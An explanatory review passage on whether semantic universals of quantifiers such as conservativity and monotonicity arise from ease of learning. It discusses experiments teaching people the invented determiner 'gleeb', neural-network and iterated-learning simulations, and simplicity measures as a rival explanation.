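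Spenader and de Villiers, in *Are conservative quantifiers easier to learn?* (2019), repeated the experiment with "not all" and "not only" and could not reproduce the difference. They also tried a new method, in which a puppet judged scenes with toy figures and corrected the false ones by adding or removing objects. Their four experiments gave these results, with the invented word "flep" replacing "gleeb" in the last two:

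| Participants | Method | Conservative meaning | Non-conservative meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 adults | original cards | not all: 56% correct | not only: 69% correct |
| 21 children | original cards | not all: 60% | not only: 68% |
| 16 children | toy figures | all: 98.5% | only: 96.6% |
| 37 children | toy figures | not all: 63% | not only: 54% |

None of the differences between the two meanings was significant. Spenader and de Villiers conclude that easier learning is not a plausible explanation for conservativity. But in three of the four experiments most participants learned neither meaning, so there was little learning to compare.

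The adults' comments also cast doubt on the card task. Some of those with perfect scores for "not only" had noticed that the puppet liked any card with a boy on the beach, and had sorted the cards by that rule without using the sentence. An equally simple rule works for "not all", since the puppet then likes any card with a girl on the grass. A child in the original experiment could have used it too, so a high score doesn't prove that the child had learned a determiner.

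Knowlton, Trueswell and Papafragou changed the task in several ways in *New evidence for the unlearnability of non-conservative quantifiers* (2022). They told their adult participants that they were learning a new word, and they avoided meanings that contain "not", because negation may make a word harder to learn. In their conservative condition, "gleeb of the circles are blue" meant that all but one of the circles are blue. In the non-conservative condition, it meant that the circles outnumber the blue things by one. With three circles, two of them blue, and one blue square, the sentence is true on the conservative meaning but false on the non-conservative one, because there are also three blue things.

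After 16 training pictures, each of the 60 participants judged six new ones. Only those in the conservative condition did significantly better than chance. A second group of 60 gave the same result when the test sentences were about stars instead of the colour blue, so success did not depend on the test pictures resembling the training pictures. Another 60 received a definition of "gleeb" and an explanation of each training picture, but those in the non-conservative condition still did not do significantly better than chance.

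### Is the difficulty in the meaning or the construction?

These sentences deliberately include "of the" to show that "gleeb" is a determiner. In "gleeb girls are on the beach", "gleeb" could also be an adjective like "friendly" or a word like "only". A learner who takes it for a word like "only" can give it a non-conservative meaning without breaking the universal, which is about determiners. "Gleeb of the circles" rules out both readings, because English allows "most of the circles" but not "friendly of the circles" or "only of the circles". The earlier studies may therefore have tested something other than determiner learning in some participants. The children who so easily learned "flep" with the meaning "only" may have treated it as a synonym of "only" and not as a determiner.

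In *Adult learning of a novel quantifier tracks semantic universals*, Ramotowska, van Maanen and Szymanik (2026) also found that adults learned "not all" better than "not only" when the new word appeared in the frame "gleeb of the". Ramotowska had found no such difference in an earlier experiment without that frame. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik take this contrast as a sign that the difficulty may come from the construction around the new word rather than its meaning.

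In a fourth experiment, with 59 adults, Knowlton and colleagues used "gleeb" as a verb. Some participants read sentences like "the circles gleeb the blue circles", and others read "the circles gleeb the blue shapes". Both groups now did better than chance, with no significant difference between them. People can therefore learn a word that means "outnumber by one", and English already has the verb "outnumber". But part of the improvement may come from the wording, because the verb sentence mentions the blue shapes as a group, while learners who read "gleeb of the circles are blue" have to work out that all the blue things count.

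The frame itself may favour conservative meanings, because "of the circles" draws attention to the circles. Knowlton and his co-authors acknowledge this, but reply that "every circle" has the same effect without "of the", and that this effect and conservativity probably have a common cause. If they are right, no experiment can fully separate the effect from conservativity.

Adults have also heard conservative determiners all their lives, so their trouble with "gleeb" could be a result of the universal instead of evidence of its origin. Young children would be a better test, since they know fewer determiners. But Hunter and Lidz, like Spenader and de Villiers, used sentences without "of the" and tested 19 or fewer children per group.

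## Do people show the same pattern, and is simplicity the better explanation?

Ramotowska and colleagues' experiment comparing "not all" with "not only" also tested adults on monotonicity and quantity, which allows a fuller comparison with the networks.

### Adults learning an invented word

They recruited 395 native English speakers online and left out 23 who made a mistake in a simple attention check. Each of the remaining 372 learned one of eight meanings of "gleeb". On every trial, the screen showed a sentence such as "Gleeb of the squares are red" above a row of one to eight coloured shapes. The participant pressed a key for true or false and then saw whether the answer was right. After 84 such trials, the participant judged 12 more without feedback, six true and six false.

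The table gives the results for those last 12 trials. Someone who guesses gets 50% right on average, and ten or more right about 2% of the time.

| Meaning of "gleeb" | Participants | Average accuracy | Share with at least 10 of 12 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 3 | 49 | 81% | 51% |
| at most 2 | 44 | 67% | 30% |
| between 3 and 6 | 46 | 67% | 22% |
| an even number | 46 | 58% | 22% |
| the first 3 | 50 | 70% | 24% |
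| the last 3 | 47 | 70% | 23% |
| not all | 44 | 67% | 43% |
| not only | 46 | 53% | 4% |

Participants learned "at least 3" significantly better than each of the five meanings below it in the table, and "not all" significantly better than "not only". These results match the networks' results for quantity and for upward monotone quantifiers.

"At most 2" is downward monotone but does not fit the pattern. People learned it no better than "between 3 and 6", and its advantage over "an even number" was not significant. The comparison with "between 3 and 6" is close to one in which the networks clearly learned "at most 3" more easily than "at least 6 or at most 2", the exact negation of "between 3 and 5". The experiment therefore supports an advantage in people only for upward monotone quantifiers.

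Ramotowska and her co-authors suggest that some participants had learned "at most 2" but made mistakes in applying it. When no shape had the colour in the sentence, accuracy for "at most 2" and "an even number" was only 50%, compared with 87% for "at least 3" and "between 3 and 6". Other experiments have also found that people struggle to accept a quantified sentence as true when nothing fits the description. But this difficulty cannot explain the whole gap. The test trials covered every number of matching shapes from zero to eight, so at most four of the 12 displays for "at most 2" could have had no matching shapes. Even if four did, accuracy on the other eight would be only about 76%.

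Familiar words may also have helped. Asked at the end what "gleeb" meant, many participants wrote "most", "some" or "half", and such a guess may come closer to some of the eight meanings than to others. Ramotowska and colleagues therefore divided participants into those who named the right meaning, those who named a wrong determiner, and everyone else, and repeated the analysis with these groups held constant. The results changed in several ways:

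- "Not all" kept its advantage over "not only".
- "At least 3" kept its advantage over "at most 2" and "an even number", but they no longer report a significant one over "between 3 and 6".
- "Between 3 and 6" now had a significant advantage over "an even number", so convexity seemed to matter.
- The quantity effect was no longer significant. The closest comparison was between "at least 3" and "the last 3" (p = 0.067).

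The second analysis is hard to interpret because naming the right meaning is a result of learning. Controlling for it removes part of the advantage the experiment was meant to measure, so the loss of the quantity effect is only weak evidence against quantity.

Unlike these adults, animals have no experience of determiners that could affect what they learn. In their book manuscript, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik cite a 2019 experiment by Chemla, Dautriche and colleagues in which baboons learned monotone rules and convex rules more easily than rules with a gap. The baboons found the first two kinds equally easy, which fits the looser wording of the monotonicity universal better than the strict one.

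### Learning without corrections

Both the participants and the networks received feedback after every training example, and half of the examples were false. Children mostly hear true sentences, which makes it hard for them to reject a meaning that is too broad. A child who thinks "every" means "some" will rarely hear a sentence that proves the guess wrong, because when every box is on the shelf, some boxes are too.

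In *A note on the representation and learning of quantificational determiners*, Katzir, Lan and Peled describe a learner that needs only true sentences as data. It represents each candidate meaning as a semantic automaton, a simple machine that reads the objects in A one at a time and changes state depending on whether each is also in B. The learner adds the number of bits needed to describe the automaton to the number needed to reproduce the observed examples with it, and prefers the meaning with the smallest total.

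Suppose a child hears "gleeb boxes are on the shelf" five times, when 5 of 5, 3 of 6, 6 of 7, 8 of 13 and 6 of 11 boxes are on the shelf. "Any number of" has a tiny automaton but fits the examples loosely, while "exactly 3, 5, 6 or 8" fits them tightly but has a large automaton. "At least 3" has a fairly small automaton and fits the examples fairly well.

An automaton that fits the examples more tightly lets the learner encode them in fewer bits. At each step, the next item is a box on the shelf, a box elsewhere, or the end of the row. A step takes two bits if the automaton allows all three and one bit if it allows only two. "Any number of" always allows all three, so the 47 steps in the five examples take 94 bits. With "at least 3", a row cannot end before the third box on the shelf, so 24 of the steps take one bit less and the total falls to 70 bits. The learner has to encode the larger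 automaton only once, while the saving grows with every new example.

A learner of this kind can reject a meaning that is too broad without being corrected. But Katzir and colleagues consider only quantifiers that depend on the sizes of A ∩ B and A \ B. All of these are conservative and quantitative, so the proposal cannot explain those two universals. It also leaves open whether the networks would learn the same quantifiers easily if they were trained only on true sentences.

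### From individual learners to a language

Even if everyone finds monotone quantifiers slightly easier to learn, languages won't necessarily come to have words for them. The linking hypothesis assumes that they will. In *Monotone Quantifiers Emerge via Iterated Learning*, Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2021) simulated one way this could happen.

In iterated learning, each generation learns from the previous one and then teaches the next. Each generation in this simulation had ten small networks, and each network represented one quantifier. A situation consisted of ten objects in A, each either in B or not, which gives 1,024 possible situations. The first networks had random weights, so their quantifiers were random, and most were far from monotone. Each later network learned from the true-or-false outputs of one randomly chosen network in the previous generation. The simulation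 ran for 300 generations.

The networks were trained on judgments about only a sample of situations, so they had to generalize to the rest. If all networks tend to err in the same direction, small errors add up over the generations. Carcassi and his co-authors used samples of 200, 512, 715 and 1,024 situations, and each network went through its sample either four or eight times. They ran every combination 20 times.

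Monotonicity spread when the networks copied their teachers well enough to preserve a pattern but still made some errors. With the smallest sample and four passes over it, they learned too little for any pattern to spread, and monotone quantifiers did not emerge. With more training, the average degree of monotonicity rose, in many settings to nearly 1. With still more, the networks copied their teachers so accurately that the quantifiers changed very slowly.

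However, about 79% of the perfectly monotone quantifiers were unlike any determiner. They depended only on whether one particular object was in B, so they worked like a name, as in "Anna passed", which is true or false regardless of how anyone else did. Such quantifiers are not quantitative. They were easy for the networks because each object always had the same place in the input, and a network only had to copy or reverse one number.

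In another experiment, Carcassi and colleagues shuffled the objects before each learner saw them, so the networks could no longer pass on information about a particular object. Most of the resulting quantifiers still had a high degree of monotonicity. Some were true, or false, in almost every situation, while others switched between true and false at a rough threshold, like a vague version of "at least 4". Shuffling alone does not explain this, because with ten objects only 22 of the 2,048 quantitative quantifiers, about 1%, are monotone.

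The simulations therefore support the link between learning and language for monotonicity. They do not explain quantity, which emerged only when shuffling enforced it, or conservativity, which the input format guaranteed. They also failed to produce some of the most common determiners. "Some" switches from false to true at the first object in B, and "every" at the last, but thresholds at these extremes never evolved. Few situations reveal where such a threshold lies, so learners easily lose it. Carcassi and colleagues, whose networks never used quantifiers to communicate, point to other models in which the need to communicate accurately favours extreme thresholds.

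### Simplicity as a rival explanation

Simple meanings may be both easier to learn and more likely to be expressed by a single word. Ease of learning would then be a side effect of simplicity and not the reason for the universals.

One measure of simplicity is description length, the length of the shortest formula for a meaning in a chosen formal language. In *Quantifiers satisfying semantic universals have shorter minimal description length*, van de Pol, Lodder and colleagues (2023), including Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, calculated it for 24,632 quantifiers. Their formal language has operators for sets and logic, which Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld later adopted for their grammar, and others that compare numbers or pick out the object at a given position. They measured length by counting operators. For example, "at most one" is 2 > |A ∩ B|, which has three operators: "greater than",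 "size of" and "intersection".

On average, quantifiers that satisfied any one of the three universals had shorter formulas than those that did not. The difference was only 0.17 or 0.18 standard deviations for each universal, but it was 0.81 between quantifiers that satisfied all three and the rest. Simplicity thus seems to account for conservativity, which did not make quantifiers easier for the networks to learn.

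But the formal language treats A and B alike, as the networks' input did. Swapping A and B in a formula never changes its length, so description length may explain why determiners ignore the objects unique to one set, but not why that set is always B.

The choice of operators in the language also affects description length, and can decide which of two quantifiers counts as simpler. "Exactly 3" is |A ∩ B| = 3 and "at least 3" is |A ∩ B| > 2, so both have three operators, although only "at least 3" is monotone. Without "=", "exactly 3" needs a longer formula, such as one that combines "more than 2" with "fewer than 4". Without ">", "at least 3" needs the longer formula, because it has to exclude zero, one and two separately.

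Van de Pol and colleagues acknowledge this dependence but defend their choice. They cite work by Piantadosi and others in which "and", "or" and "not" better predicted how people learn concepts than some logically equivalent sets of operators did. Such evidence may be hard to obtain for quantifiers. In *Cognitive Thermometers*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report that Carcassi and Szymanik simulated concept-learning experiments in 2023 and could recover the learner's true operators in well under 1% of them.

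Van de Pol and her co-authors got different results with a different measure of simplicity. They listed the situations in a fixed order, wrote 1 where a quantifier is true and 0 where it is false, and estimated how far the Lempel–Ziv algorithm could compress the sequence. Monotone quantifiers were again simpler, though only barely in a second collection with longer formulas. Quantitative quantifiers were no simpler than others, and conservative ones were more complex. The team had first tried this measure in a 2019 conference paper, on the pairs of quantifiers that the networks had learned. The monotone quantifiers were also simpler in that paper, and "most" and the invented quantifier M were exactly equally simple.

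Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik directly compared simplicity with learning as explanations for monotonicity. Using Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld's networks, they ran a regression to see how well ease of learning and description length each predict a quantifier's degree of monotonicity. Ease of learning was a much stronger predictor. It explained significantly more of the variation than description length alone, and adding description length to ease of learning improved the prediction very little. They don't report the coefficients.

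The regression makes it unlikely that monotone quantifiers are easy for networks only because their formulas are short, at least in this formal language. But description length is a rough measure of simplicity, since it is a whole number of symbols and depends on the chosen operators, while the learning measure is continuous. It could therefore predict poorly even if simplicity were the true cause. The regression also predicts which quantifiers are monotone, not which ones have words in real languages, so it cannot show whether words tend to express monotone quantifiers because these are easy to learn or because they are simple.

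Another rival explanation is efficient communication, the idea that languages balance simplicity against how accurately speakers can convey what they mean. According to the 2026 manuscript, Steinert-Threlkeld found in 2021 that artificial languages closer to the best possible balance had more monotone quantifiers.

### Do all learners find the same meanings easy?

Like simplicity, ease of learning might depend on an arbitrary choice, here the choice of learner. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik respond with what they call the ease-of-learning invariance thesis, which holds that all sufficiently general learners share one ordering of meanings from easy to hard, and that semantic universals follow that ordering. One learner may need far more examples than another, but both should find the same meanings easier.

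They model the thesis on a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Switching to another programming language changes this length by at most a constant c, however complex the object is. If two objects differ in complexity by less than 2c, switching languages can therefore reverse which one is more complex. A similar variation between learners could matter a great deal for determiners, since the quantifiers in question are all fairly simple.

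Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik concede that the thesis is false without restrictions, because of the no-free-lunch theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s. If a network has seen a quantifier's truth value in every situation but one, two possible quantifiers fit the data, one true in the remaining situation and one false. The network makes the same guess in either case, so it is right for one quantifier and wrong for the other. Averaged over all possible quantifiers, every learner therefore does equally well on situations it has not seen. A learner that always made the opposite guess would do badly on the quantifiers that the network learns easily, and well on the ones it has trouble learning.

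Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik therefore limit the thesis to cognitively plausible, general learners and to the kinds of meanings that human languages use. They call defining these limits the central problem for their research. The limits have to be defined independently of the learning results, or a defender of the thesis could dismiss any learner whose results contradict it as not general enough.

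The main evidence for a shared ordering is that LSTMs and Transformers largely agree. People agree with them only in part, since adults did not find "at most 2" easier than "between 3 and 6". The iterated-learning simulations give another reason to doubt a shared ordering. When each object had a fixed place in the networks' input, the quantifiers that spread most were not quantitative, whereas the LSTMs in the 2019 experiments learned a quantitative quantifier faster than the alternatives. The simulations and the 2019 experiments used different quantifiers, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but they suggest that the advantage of quantitative meanings depends partly on how the objects are presented to the learner.
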